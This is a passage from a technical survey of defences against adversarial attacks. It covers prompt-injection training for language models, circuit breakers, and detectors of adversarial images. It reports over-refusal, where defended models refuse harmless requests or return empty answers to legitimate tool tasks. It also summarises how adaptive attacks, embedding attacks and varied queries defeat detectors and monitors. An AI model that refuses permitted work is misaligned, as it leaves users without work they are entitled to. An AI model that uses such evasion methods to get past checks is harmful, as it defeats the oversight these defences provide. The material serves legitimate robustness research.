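G is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the good answer, and B is the same for the bad one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is set to 0.1. At the start, G and B are both 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training lowers the log-probability of the bad answer by 20 and doesn't change that of the good answer, the loss falls to about 0.13.

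Chen and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign on Llama 3 8B against GCG and two other optimised attacks. The best of the three attacks succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended model, 45% against StruQ and 8% against SecAlign, even though training had included only simple injections. The test covered 208 prompts, and every injection was an instruction to print the same short phrase.

This kind of training adds no computation when the model answers. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) lists two alternatives: separate injection detectors, and systems that keep outside text away from the component that plans actions.

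### Later evaluations

More recent tests confirm the protection against simple injections but show that it is weaker against attackers who adapt. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, applied an improved version of the recipe to Llama 3.3 70B. Fixed attacks from six benchmarks succeeded at most 4.0% of the time. GCG, which adapts to the model, succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 53.8% against the original SecAlign recipe and 98.1% against the undefended model. Chen and colleagues also report that newer automated attacks get through, and conclude that prompt injection isn't solved.

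Training on generated prompts doesn't remove this weakness either. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker model against their finished GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily.

The clearest re-evaluation of circuit breakers used attacks on the input embeddings, the numbers into which the model first converts each token. Zou and colleagues had reported that such attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time against Mistral and 9.6% against Llama 3. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) raised both rates to 100% with a better attack. As with many image defences, much of the reported robustness had come from a search that failed to find attacks that would have worked.

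Only someone with the model's weights can alter its embeddings. Schwinn and Geisler call the attack unrealistically strong for testing proprietary models, and it also broke every ordinary model they tried. So the result doesn't show how well circuit breakers withstand ordinary prompts. Schwinn and Geisler also mention early outside tests in which people found working jailbreaks by hand, which suggests the original figures for prompts were too optimistic as well.

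### Harms and tasks outside the training data

Training circuit breakers requires examples of harmful text, but not of every attack. Zou and colleagues divided their harmful text into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Each model was most resistant in its own category, and its protection in the others depended on how similar they were to that category. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. A developer who leaves a kind of harm out of the training text can therefore expect weaker protection against it.

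Training against prompt injections has carried over well to new tasks. Chen and colleagues trained Meta-SecAlign on general instructions, with no examples of a model using tools. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections against models that use tools, the attack success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.5%. When they hid between two and ten injections inside news articles, the rate fell from 52.9% to zero, although the training injections had appeared only at the start or end of the data. The method does not defend against jailbreaks, because it assumes that the user is honest.

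The training by Guo and colleagues partly covers both kinds of misuse. Its tasks included no jailbreaks and were simple enough for a short program to grade. Yet when the system instructions contained a safety policy, the share of unsafe answers fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, probably because a harmful request now counted as a low-priority instruction that conflicted with a higher-priority one.

### Over-refusal without a filter

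Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, and its rate is equivalent to a detector's false positive rate. Zou and colleagues measured it on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Circuit breakers raised refusals from 11 to 31 for Llama 3 and from 10 to 17 for Mistral, though the increase for Mistral could be due to chance. R2D2 refused 53 requests, and Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 103.

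They also built a simple detector that reads the model's internal states and stops the answer if it looks harmful. They set its threshold so that it refused about as many WildChat requests as the model with circuit breakers. On Llama 3, the average success rate across plain harmful requests and four attacks was 6.8% against the detector and 3.1% against circuit breakers. Training with circuit breakers therefore gave somewhat better protection at about the same rate of refusals for harmless users, even though the attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

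Training against injections can make a model refuse far more often. In the training data for StruQ and SecAlign, the simulated injection is usually a harmless question at the end of the prompt. A model can get these examples right by ignoring whatever comes last, without checking whether it came from the user. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* by putting two harmless exam questions in one prompt. The table shows how often each model refused to answer them.

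| Model | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Chen and colleagues found the same shortcut in models that use tools to carry out tasks. The user's request often comes last in these systems, after a long list of system instructions. In one example, a user asked the model to read a letter from the landlord and adjust a rent payment, and the model returned an empty answer. Llama 3.3 70B completed 59.8% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a tool-use benchmark, without the defense and 15.5% after training with injections only at the end. The original SecAlign tests missed the problem because they measured usefulness only on general chat questions.

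The remedy was to put about half of the simulated injections at the start of the data. This raised the completion rate to 84.5%, and attacks still rarely succeeded. (The gain over the undefended model is peculiar to Llama 3.3 70B, and three other models completed slightly fewer tasks after the full training.)

Certain words can also trigger refusals. Li and colleagues tested this on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. Llama 3 refused 7.1% of them before defensive training, 12.4% after StruQ and 15.9% after SecAlign. Mistral's rate rose from 2.7% to 15.0% with StruQ but fell to zero with SecAlign, so the effect depends on the model as well as the method. Some separate filters were much more sensitive to such words.

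Including enough harmless examples that look like attacks in the training data can reduce over-refusal. Guo and colleagues trained a model on tasks in which a request looks forbidden but isn't, such as a request for a password that the system instructions describe as not confidential, and counted refusals as failures. Without these tasks, the model's average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7% and its safety score from 95.7% to 97.4%. But its score on harmless requests that resemble attacks fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness score on sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Measuring only resistance to attacks would therefore have favored the version that refuses more harmless requests.

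## How detectors work, and how they fare against attackers who know them

Defensive training can make a language model refuse harmless requests, and the developer has to retrain the model to change that. A detector is a separate test that leaves the model unchanged, so an operator can trade missed attacks against false positives by moving a threshold. Most of the evidence on detectors comes from image classifiers, where many detectors work well against attackers who don't know about them, but nearly all have failed against attackers who do.

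### What a detector can measure

The most direct approach is to train a second classifier to tell attacked images from harmless ones. Carlini and Wagner describe two designs from 2017 that work on the image itself. One adds a class for attacked images to the original classifier, and the other is a separate network that labels each image as attacked or harmless. Metzen and colleagues' side network uses the classifier's internal states instead. All three need attacked images for training.

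Another approach measures how unusual an image is. The last hidden layer of a classifier turns an image x into a list of numbers F(x), and images of the same class tend to lie close together there. For an image that the classifier calls a dog, the detector computes its density among the training images of dogs:

density(x) = average over training dogs s of exp(−‖F(x) − F(s)‖² / σ²)

The constant σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. With σ = 1, a training image of a dog at a distance of 0.5 contributes 0.78 to the average, while one at a distance of 3 contributes about 0.0001. The detector rejects images with a low density, since an image classified as a dog but far from all the training images of dogs may be an altered image of a cat.

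Detectors can also check whether the classifier's answer stays the same when the image is slightly altered. Attacks often move an image just across the boundary between two classes, so blurring it or adding noise may restore the original answer. Some detectors instead switch off neurons in the network at random, a technique called dropout, and measure how much the predictions vary over about 30 runs.

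These tests check one image at a time. An online service can also look for patterns across many queries, because a black-box attacker who searches by trial and error has to send many similar images.

### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing is a disagreement test. For colour photographs, Xu and colleagues combine three simplifications: reducing each colour value from 256 levels to 32, replacing each pixel with the median of a 2-by-2 block, and averaging similar patches of the image. The detector then works like this:

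1. Run the classifier on the original image and record the probability of each class.
2. Make one copy of the image with each simplification, and run the classifier on every copy.
3. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and those of the original.
4. Use the largest of these sums as the suspicion score.
5. Reject the image if the score exceeds the threshold.

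If g(x) is the list of probabilities for the original image and g(xᵢ) the list for copy i, the score is

score(x) = max over i of ‖g(x) − g(xᵢ)‖₁

The score ranges from 0, when the two predictions are identical, to 2, when the classifier is completely certain of a different class each time. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives a harmless picture a 90% probability of "cat", and 85% after blurring. The probability of "dog" rises from 10% to 15%, so the score is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. If an attacked picture of a cat gets 95% for "dog" before blurring and 10% after, the score is 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.70.

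The simplifications work against different kinds of change. For handwritten digits, the detector reduces every pixel to black or white with a cutoff at 0.5. An attacker who raises a background value from 0.1 to 0.4 achieves nothing, because 0.4 still rounds to 0. A single pixel raised from 0 to 1 survives the rounding, but the median filter usually removes it, since most of the neighbouring pixels are still 0. Taking the largest score covers both cases, but it also makes false positives more likely, because a harmless image is rejected if any one simplification distorts it too much.

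Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of harmless training images score above it. They decided against the threshold with the highest overall accuracy because real inputs are mostly harmless and a detector with many false positives would be useless.

The table shows the results on images not used to set the threshold. The attackers did not know about the detector.

| Dataset | Threshold | FPR | Successful attacks flagged | Failed attacks flagged |
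|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 3.98% | 98.15% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 4.93% | 84.53% | 22.22% |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 8.33% | 85.94% | 25.00% |

The threshold for digits is tiny because simplifying a digit barely affects the classifier, whereas simplifying a photograph can change the classifier's prediction. On ImageNet, the false positive rate exceeded the 5% target. Setting a threshold on a few hundred images gives only an estimate of how many new images will exceed it.

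Detection rates also vary widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged every successful image from one strong ℓ2 attack but only 20.8% of those from a simple one-step attack. Xu and colleagues suspect that the one-step attack makes larger changes, which remain after the simplification. Lowering the FPR also greatly reduces detection. At an FPR of 1.28%, the detector flagged only 61.88% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10.

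Xu and colleagues also tested an attack that Warren He and others designed to evade feature squeezing. On MNIST it succeeded 68% of the time when any wrong label would do, but it often produced images that looked obviously wrong. When they clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, a common limit for MNIST, the success rate fell to 1%. That result probably overstates the protection, because an attack that aimed to stay within 0.3 from the start might have done better. Xu and colleagues didn't run this test on photographs.

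Randomizing the black-and-white cutoff reduced the unclipped attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. Designing the attack to work against several possible cutoffs at once raised the rate to 46.5%, but made its changes to the images even more visible.

### The same threshold rule for vision-language models

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses the same rule in SAEgis, a detector for models that answer questions about images. The detector relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the model's internal state using at most 64 of 32,768 features at a time. The developers compared 800 clean images with 100 attacked ones and selected the 256 features whose activity rose most under attack. SAEgis counts how many of these are active in each part of an image and averages the counts.

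The attacked images determine which features matter, but the threshold again depends only on clean images. For a target FPR of 2%, the threshold is the 98% quantile of 100 clean images' scores. When the test images were of the same kind, the version that combines three layers of the model flagged 97.0% of attacks on average, with an FPR of roughly 2%.

The rule controls the FPR only if new images resemble those used to set the threshold. In one experiment, the developers set up a single-layer version on everyday photographs and tested it on medical images. It flagged 92 of 100 attacked images, but only 69.1% of the images it flagged were attacks. It therefore flagged about 133 images in total (92/0.691), so 41 of the 100 clean images were false positives instead of the expected two.

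Combining three layers reduced the 41 false positives to about 13. In the opposite direction, from medical images to ordinary photographs, the combined version still flagged up to 22 of 100 clean images, and a simpler detector in the same study flagged all of them. Anyone whose images differ from the calibration set may therefore face a far higher false positive rate than the operator intended, even if nobody is attacking the system.

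The main experiments used existing attacks, which were not designed to evade SAEgis, so they don't show how it would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner used MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test ten detection methods from seven papers. Their attackers had the three levels of knowledge described earlier, from being unaware of the detector to having full access to it.

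Even against the weakest attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had claimed. Most developers had tested their detectors with simple attacks, but Carlini and Wagner used a stronger one. The table gives some of the results.

| Detector | Dataset | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class or separate network | CIFAR-10 | 70% | 40% |
| Side network of Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 28% |
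| First stage of a cascade | MNIST | 62% | 37% |
| First stage of a cascade | CIFAR-10 | 56% | 40% |

The developers of the two detectors in the first row did not claim that either worked on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, both detected about 98% of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner's version of the side network detected 99% of simple attacks, but they found it hard to train, so a better-trained one might have fewer false positives.

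The cascade tests several layers of the classifier in turn and rejects an image if any stage rejects it, so false positives accumulate. Its developers had found that the first stage flagged 80% of attacks with no false positives, and adding stages adds few false positives if each stage's false positive rate is near zero. With a rate of 37% per stage, however, five independent stages would accept only 0.63⁵, or about 10%, of harmless images. The actual cascade rejected 92% of harmless images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

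Another detector worked on MNIST because the digits sit in the middle of the image, so the pixels at the edge are almost always exactly black. Attacks tended to brighten these pixels slightly, which made attacked images easy to recognise. The photographs in CIFAR-10 have no such border, and the difference disappeared there. An attacker who knew about the test could also leave the edge pixels unchanged.

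The density test also worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where an attacked image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time. For example, a cat image altered to be classified as a dog usually looked more typical of dogs than the original did of cats. The dropout test did better, detecting 75% of attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

The strongest attacker evaded all ten detectors, but they differed in how much more the attacker had to change the image. On MNIST, the extra-class detector raised the average ℓ2 change from 2.05 to 2.26, while the density test raised it to 3.81 and dropout to 3.68. People could start to notice changes of those two larger sizes. On CIFAR-10, dropout made the necessary change about five times as large, but people still couldn't see it.

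The dropout detector also shows that testing with a weak attack can overstate robustness. It still flagged 60% of the attacked images in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it, but a better attack later succeeded 98% of the time.

Keeping the trained detector secret helped little. An attacker who knew only the type of detector trained a copy on separate data, attacked the copy and used the resulting images against the real system. Against the extra-class detector, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as without a detector, and needed changes to the images that were only 4% larger.

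Carlini and Wagner also ask developers to report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% instead of overall accuracy. In a test with equal numbers of attacked and harmless images, a detector that flags 20% of attacks and no harmless images has an accuracy of 60% and could be useful. A detector that flags every attack and 80% of harmless images has the same accuracy, but it would make most systems unusable.

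### Why the 2021 re-evaluation fixed the false positive rate first

An attack's success rate depends on the detector's threshold, and developers and attackers could each choose one that favours them. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, therefore fixed the FPR, at 5% or 50%, before measuring attack success. The attack success rate is then the share of attacked images that get the wrong label the attacker chose and also pass the detector. (Whether 5% is tolerable depends on the base rate, since most flags can be false if attacks are rare.)

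They re-evaluated four detectors that no one had yet broken:

- The honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier during training. Attacks tend to reproduce these patterns, and the detector looks for their traces in the internal states.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second classifier on the internal states.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier's answer with that of a second classifier that works on a transformed image.
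- The steganalysis detector looks for unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels, as software for finding hidden messages does.

The table gives the result of the more successful of two attacks, both by someone with full access to the detector. The original figures come from the detectors' developers.

| Detector | Original success rate, ε = 0.01 | New rate at 5% FPR, ε = 0.01 | New rate at 5% FPR, ε = 0.031 | New rate at 50% FPR, ε = 0.031 |
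|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

The last column shows that a stricter threshold wouldn't have fixed these detectors. Even an operator who rejected half of all harmless images would have let most attacks through. Many attacked images had lower suspicion scores than harmless ones, so lowering the threshold would have rejected those harmless images first.

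Earlier tests had missed these attacks because an attacker must evade the detector and make the classifier mislabel the image at the same time, and a search can easily overdo one and fail at the other. For instance, it may produce an image that the detector scores as extremely harmless but the classifier still labels correctly. Bryniarski and colleagues balanced the two goals better. The developers of the honeypot defence and Dense Layer Analysis confirmed that the finished images evaded their detectors. The result for the steganalysis detector is slightly less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues had to rebuild the code and replaced the detector's final classifier.

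### Training a detector on attacks designed to evade it

If a detector fails because it was not trained on attacks aimed at it, adversarial training, which adds such attacks to its training data, might help. This approach has clearly failed in one case and apparently succeeded in another.

One disagreement test adds noise to an image and checks whether the score of another class rises unusually fast. If an attack has turned a cat into a "dog", noise tends to bring back some of the evidence for "cat". The test's developers reported that it detected 99% of attacked images on CIFAR-10 while flagging 1% of harmless ones. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) designed an attack against the test with a budget of 8/255. It then detected at most 2.2% of attacked images, even when it flagged 5% of harmless ones.

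Hosseini and colleagues then trained a small network to recognise the new attack from the same scores. It detected 62.7% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 1.7% once the attack also targeted the new network. They then attacked and retrained the detector for 25 rounds, using 1,000 new attacked images and 1,000 harmless ones each time. The final version detected 83.1% of the earlier attacks but only 2.9% of attacks aimed at it.

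They conclude that the classifier's output scores can't separate attacked images from harmless ones. The experiment supports this for the small detectors they tried, but it is weaker evidence about detectors that examine the whole image.

In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) trained detectors of that kind. Their method, RADAR, keeps the classifier fixed and uses a full image network as the detector. For every batch, it generates images designed to fool both networks, then trains the detector to flag them. The table shows the average attack success rate over six network designs at an FPR of 5% and a budget of 16/255. The ImageNet test used 50 of the usual 1,000 classes.

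| Dataset | Before RADAR | After RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84–85% | 1–2% |
| Street-view house numbers | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 98–99% | 0% |

These results are far better than those of Hosseini and colleagues. RADAR's detectors can use the whole image and are trained on new attacks in every batch, and the budget is twice as large, which may make the attacks easier to recognise. But the tests used only the attack from training and a closely related one, both from Bryniarski and colleagues. Attacks of a different kind might succeed more often.

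A further experiment suggests that the figures near zero are too low. When Lapid and colleagues varied the budget, the attacks generally succeeded more often with smaller budgets, in some cases up to 17% of the time. A budget of 16/255 also permits smaller changes, so attacks with that budget should succeed at least as often. Athalye and colleagues list a lower success rate with a larger budget as a sign of a failing attack. The detector was trained on attacks with a budget of 16/255, so it may have learned to recognise large changes better than small ones.

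Lapid and colleagues say that their method avoids the loss of clean accuracy that comes with training a robust classifier. The classifier itself doesn't change, but the detector's success rates assume a false positive rate of 5%, so it would still reject 5% of harmless inputs. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers gets 92.40% of clean images right. If the detector rejected correctly and incorrectly classified images at the same rate, only about 87.8% of clean images would pass it and get a correct answer. That is close to the 87.14% clean accuracy of the 2018 PGD model, which rejects nothing.

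### Watching for repeated queries

A detector that misses most individual attempts can still identify an attacker who needs many. Feature squeezing flagged 22.22% of failed attacks on CIFAR-10 and 4.93% of harmless images. Suppose an attacker and a harmless user each send 100 images, and the service blocks anyone with at least 13 flags. If every flag were independent, the service would block about 99% of such attackers and roughly 0.1% of harmless users. Blocking people after a single flag would instead give a harmless user a 64% chance of being blocked within 20 images.

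In practice, flags aren't independent, so these numbers are optimistic. The SAEgis results suggest that a service calibrated on holiday photographs might wrongly flag nearly every medical scan a user uploads. Also, the feature squeezing test used finished attacks that had failed, not the intermediate attempts of an attacker's search.

Other detectors look for similar queries. A black-box attacker typically sends hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one picture, which few ordinary users do. The service stores a compact fingerprint of each recent query and raises an alarm when too many are nearly the same. Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed such a detector in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Its false positives would mainly affect people with a legitimate reason to send similar images, such as consecutive video frames.

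Attackers who adapt have beaten these detectors too. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) varied the queries enough to avoid alarms and still make progress. The attacks' success rates against several recent detectors rose from almost zero to almost 100%, within what they considered a reasonable number of queries.

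An attacker can also prepare the image on a substitute model and send only the finished version, which leaves no sequence of queries to detect. Watching queries is therefore most useful when attackers can't build a good substitute and the service strictly limits how many queries they can send, including through extra accounts.

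## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying it correctly?

Detecting an attacked image has a smaller advantage over labelling it correctly than it seems. A detector only has to notice that something is wrong with a picture, while a robust classifier also has to recover what the picture showed before the attack. Detection therefore seems much easier, which is partly why researchers keep proposing new detectors although informed attackers have evaded nearly all the old ones. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, with unlimited computation, anyone with a detector that withstands every attack within a budget of ε could turn it into a classifier that withstands every attack within ε/2.

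Tramèr illustrates the result with two imaginary defences for CIFAR-10. One is a classifier with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The other is a detector, which can reject inputs, with a claimed 90% at 8/255. The two claims are equivalent apart from computing time, but most researchers in 2022 would have found the detector more believable. They would have doubted the classifier at once, because the best one trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255.

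### Counting errors when a model may reject

To compare detectors with classifiers, Tramèr treats the detector and the classifier behind it as one model f, which answers every input with either a label or "reject". On an image x with the correct label y, the model fails in either of two cases:

- f(x) ≠ y, so the model mislabels or rejects the unaltered image.
- Some altered image x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε gets a wrong label.

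The robust risk with detection is the share of images on which the model fails. Subtracting it from 100% gives the robust accuracy with detection.

Rejecting a clean image counts as an error because otherwise a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score. False positives therefore directly lower robust accuracy with detection, instead of appearing as a separate rate.

Under this measure, rejecting an altered image never counts as an error, however small the change, so an attack that only makes the system reject legitimate images counts as harmless. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proposes a total loss that also counts rejections caused by the attacker, which seems a better measure for a system without a good fallback.

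### Turning a detector into a classifier

The new classifier uses the detector as it is and works like this:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it returns a label, answer with that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all inputs within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and answer with the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the detector doesn't fail on an image x at budget ε, and an attacker changes x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.

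If the detector rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different input x′ first. But the triangle inequality limits how far x′ can be from x:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector accepts x′, and x′ is within ε of x, so the detector's label for x′ must be correct too. The classifier therefore correctly labels every attacked version of x within ε/2, so its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least the detector's robust accuracy at ε. Its clean accuracy is also at least the detector's, because step 1 copies every label the detector gives.

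The budget halves because the search has to reach back as far as the attacker moved without going more than ε from x. Suppose the inputs lie on a line, with a clean picture of a cat at 0. The detector answers "cat" up to 3, rejects everything from 3 to 9 and answers "dog" beyond 9, so it withstands a budget of 8. If an attacker moves the picture to 4, a search within 4 covers everything from 0 to 8, and the only answer it finds is "cat". If the attacker moves it to 6, a search wide enough to be sure of reaching 0 also reaches 12, where the detector answers "dog".

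Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits either 00000 or 11111. If noise flips one to four bits, the result is neither word, so the receiver can tell that there was an error. To correct it, the receiver picks the closer word. This works for up to two flips, so 01001 becomes 00000. But if three flips turn 00000 into 11100, the receiver wrongly picks 11111. The code can therefore detect up to four errors but correct only up to two. In Tramèr's construction, clean images correspond to the two words and the attacker's change corresponds to the noise.

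The theorem also extends known limits on classifiers to detectors. If no classifier can exceed some robust accuracy at ε, however much computation it uses, then no detector can exceed that accuracy at 2ε. Tramèr mentions proofs that robustness requires more training data for some tasks and lowers clean accuracy for others, and both problems remain when a model can reject inputs.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

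Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector. The detector searches within ε/2 of each input for another input that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the original input. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label.

Suppose the classifier correctly labels every point within ε/2 of x. The detector then accepts x, since the search finds no other label. Suppose also that an attacker moves x to x̂, up to ε away, and the detector accepts x̂ with a wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to every point within ε/2 of x̂, including the point halfway between x and x̂. But this point is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is right, so the attack can't exist.

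Tramèr states this result for any metric, but the proof needs a point halfway between x and x̂, which doesn't always exist under some metrics. For example, if the budget is three changed pixels and x̂ differs from x in three pixels, no image differs from both by at most one and a half pixels. Under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, a halfway point always exists.

The construction lowers clean accuracy because the detector rejects every clean image on which an attack within ε/2 would succeed. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench correctly classifies 93.68% of the 10,000 test images when they are clean and at most 73.71% under attack at 8/255. If it were turned into a detector for attacks of up to 16/255, it would reject at least 1,997 of the 9,368 clean images it now labels correctly, a false positive rate of at least 21% on those images.

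*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo et al., 2023) made this approach practical by replacing the exhaustive search with a short PGD attack. The model rejects an input if PGD can change its label within 2/255, a quarter of the attacker's budget. A small CIFAR-10 network with ordinary adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 44.8% at 8/255. With rejection, robust accuracy was 63.4% in the paper's main comparison but 45.8% in another test of what appears to be the same set-up. Rejection could therefore improve robust accuracy by about 19 percentage points or by only one. If both tests used the same model, the lower figure is more credible, because a successful attack can only lower the estimate.

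Together, the two theorems show that, ignoring computation, detection at ε is as hard as classification at ε/2. A detector still has room to outperform a classifier at the same budget, because classifiers are more accurate at smaller budgets. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255.

### Checking published claims

Tramèr uses the first theorem to check whether a detector's claimed performance is plausible. If the claim implies a classifier far better than any that exists, either the detector's developers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification or they tested it against attacks that were too weak.

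Most developers report a false positive rate and a share of missed attacks instead of robust accuracy with detection, but these figures give a lower bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − clean error − FPR − missed attacks

In 2021, Raghuram and colleagues presented a detector for CIFAR-10. The classifier behind it mislabelled 5% of clean images. The detector missed at most 19% of attacks within an ℓ2 budget of 4 and flagged at most 20% of harmless images. The claimed robust accuracy with detection is therefore at least 100 − 5 − 19 − 20 = 56%. The claim may be stronger, because this calculation subtracts an image more than once if it causes more than one kind of error. By the theorem, the detector implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

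On handwritten digits, the same detector supposedly missed at most 5% of attacks within an ℓ2 budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could often replace a 3 with a real picture of an 8, and a useful detector has to accept real pictures of digits.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors. The table shows six of them: feature squeezing and the detectors by Raghuram et al., Miller et al., Lee et al., Feinman et al. and Roth et al.

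| Detector | Dataset and norm | Budget ε | Claimed accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Lee | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, ℓ2 | 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
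| Roth | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The results claimed for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best then known. Tramèr describes all 12 as far beyond the state of the art, though three exceeded it by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The claims were high mainly because most developers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, not adaptive ones.

A detector can pass this check and still be weak. Roth's noise test was one of the two detectors that passed, yet Hosseini and colleagues evaded it almost completely.

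The classifier figures date from 2021. Classifiers have improved since then, but some of the claims still look implausible. Lee's detector implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 10/255. As of April 2026, no model on RobustBench exceeded 73.71% at 8/255, and a larger perturbation budget can only lower that figure.

The check also casts doubt on RADAR, the detector trained on attacks designed to evade it. Its developers reported that at most 2% of attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, with a false positive rate of 5%. One of their classifiers mislabelled 7.6% of clean images. If the average success rate applies to that classifier, its robust accuracy with detection is at least 100 − 7.6 − 5 − 2 = 85.4%. This would imply a classifier with about 85% robust accuracy at 8/255, well above the record. But in some of the developers' tests, attacks with smaller budgets succeeded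 up to 17% of the time. At that rate the bound would be about 70%, which would not be surprising.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the check to their own best model, which rejects suspicious inputs and trains on the unlabelled test images before classifying them. It reached 73.9% at 8/255, below the best classifier's 79% at 4/255. This comparison is lenient, because 79% was the record for any network, while theirs was small and reached only 44.8% robust accuracy with ordinary adversarial training.

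### What the comparison assumes

The constructed classifier is impractical to run because it has to search everything within ε/2 of each rejected image, and even a small photograph has far too many neighbours to check. A gradient search would be faster but might miss the accepted inputs, so the proof would no longer apply.

The check is therefore convincing only if unlimited computation at prediction time doesn't make robust classification much easier. Tramèr argues that it probably doesn't. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the difficulty seems to lie in generalising to new images from limited data, and the constructed classifier uses no more training data than the detector. This evidence isn't a proof. For some artificial tasks, learning a robust classifier is possible in principle but takes too much computation, and the theorem doesn't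 rule out an efficient detector for those tasks.

Certified defences closely match the factor of two. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues had similar accuracy at twice the perturbation size, with 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. The theorem alone doesn't explain this match, because computation clearly helps with certificates. An exhaustive search could certify any model that is actually robust.

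The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The size of an adversarial patch, a small region that the attacker may repaint completely, does not obey it. For example, if one change repaints a 5-by-5 square in the top left corner of a 32-by-32 picture and another repaints a 5-by-5 square in the bottom right, each patch covers 25 pixels, but a single square patch that covers both has to cover all 1,024. Detecting patches might therefore be much easier than classifying patched images correctly. Attacks on language models usually have no limit ε on the size of the change, so the proof's step of halving ε does not apply to them.

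Finally, robust risk with detection assumes the worst possible attack. A detector that catches most attacks by people who don't know about it doesn't imply a robust classifier, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt that such a detector could exist. Its high detection rate is suspicious only when used to estimate how well it would do against every possible attack.

### Guaranteeing that a detector catches every attack

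The detector that searches for a different label is also too slow to run exactly, but a certificate can replace the search. If a classifier provides a certified radius for each input, the detector can reject every input whose radius is too small. It may reject more inputs than an exact search would, because a certificate can fail to cover a safe input.

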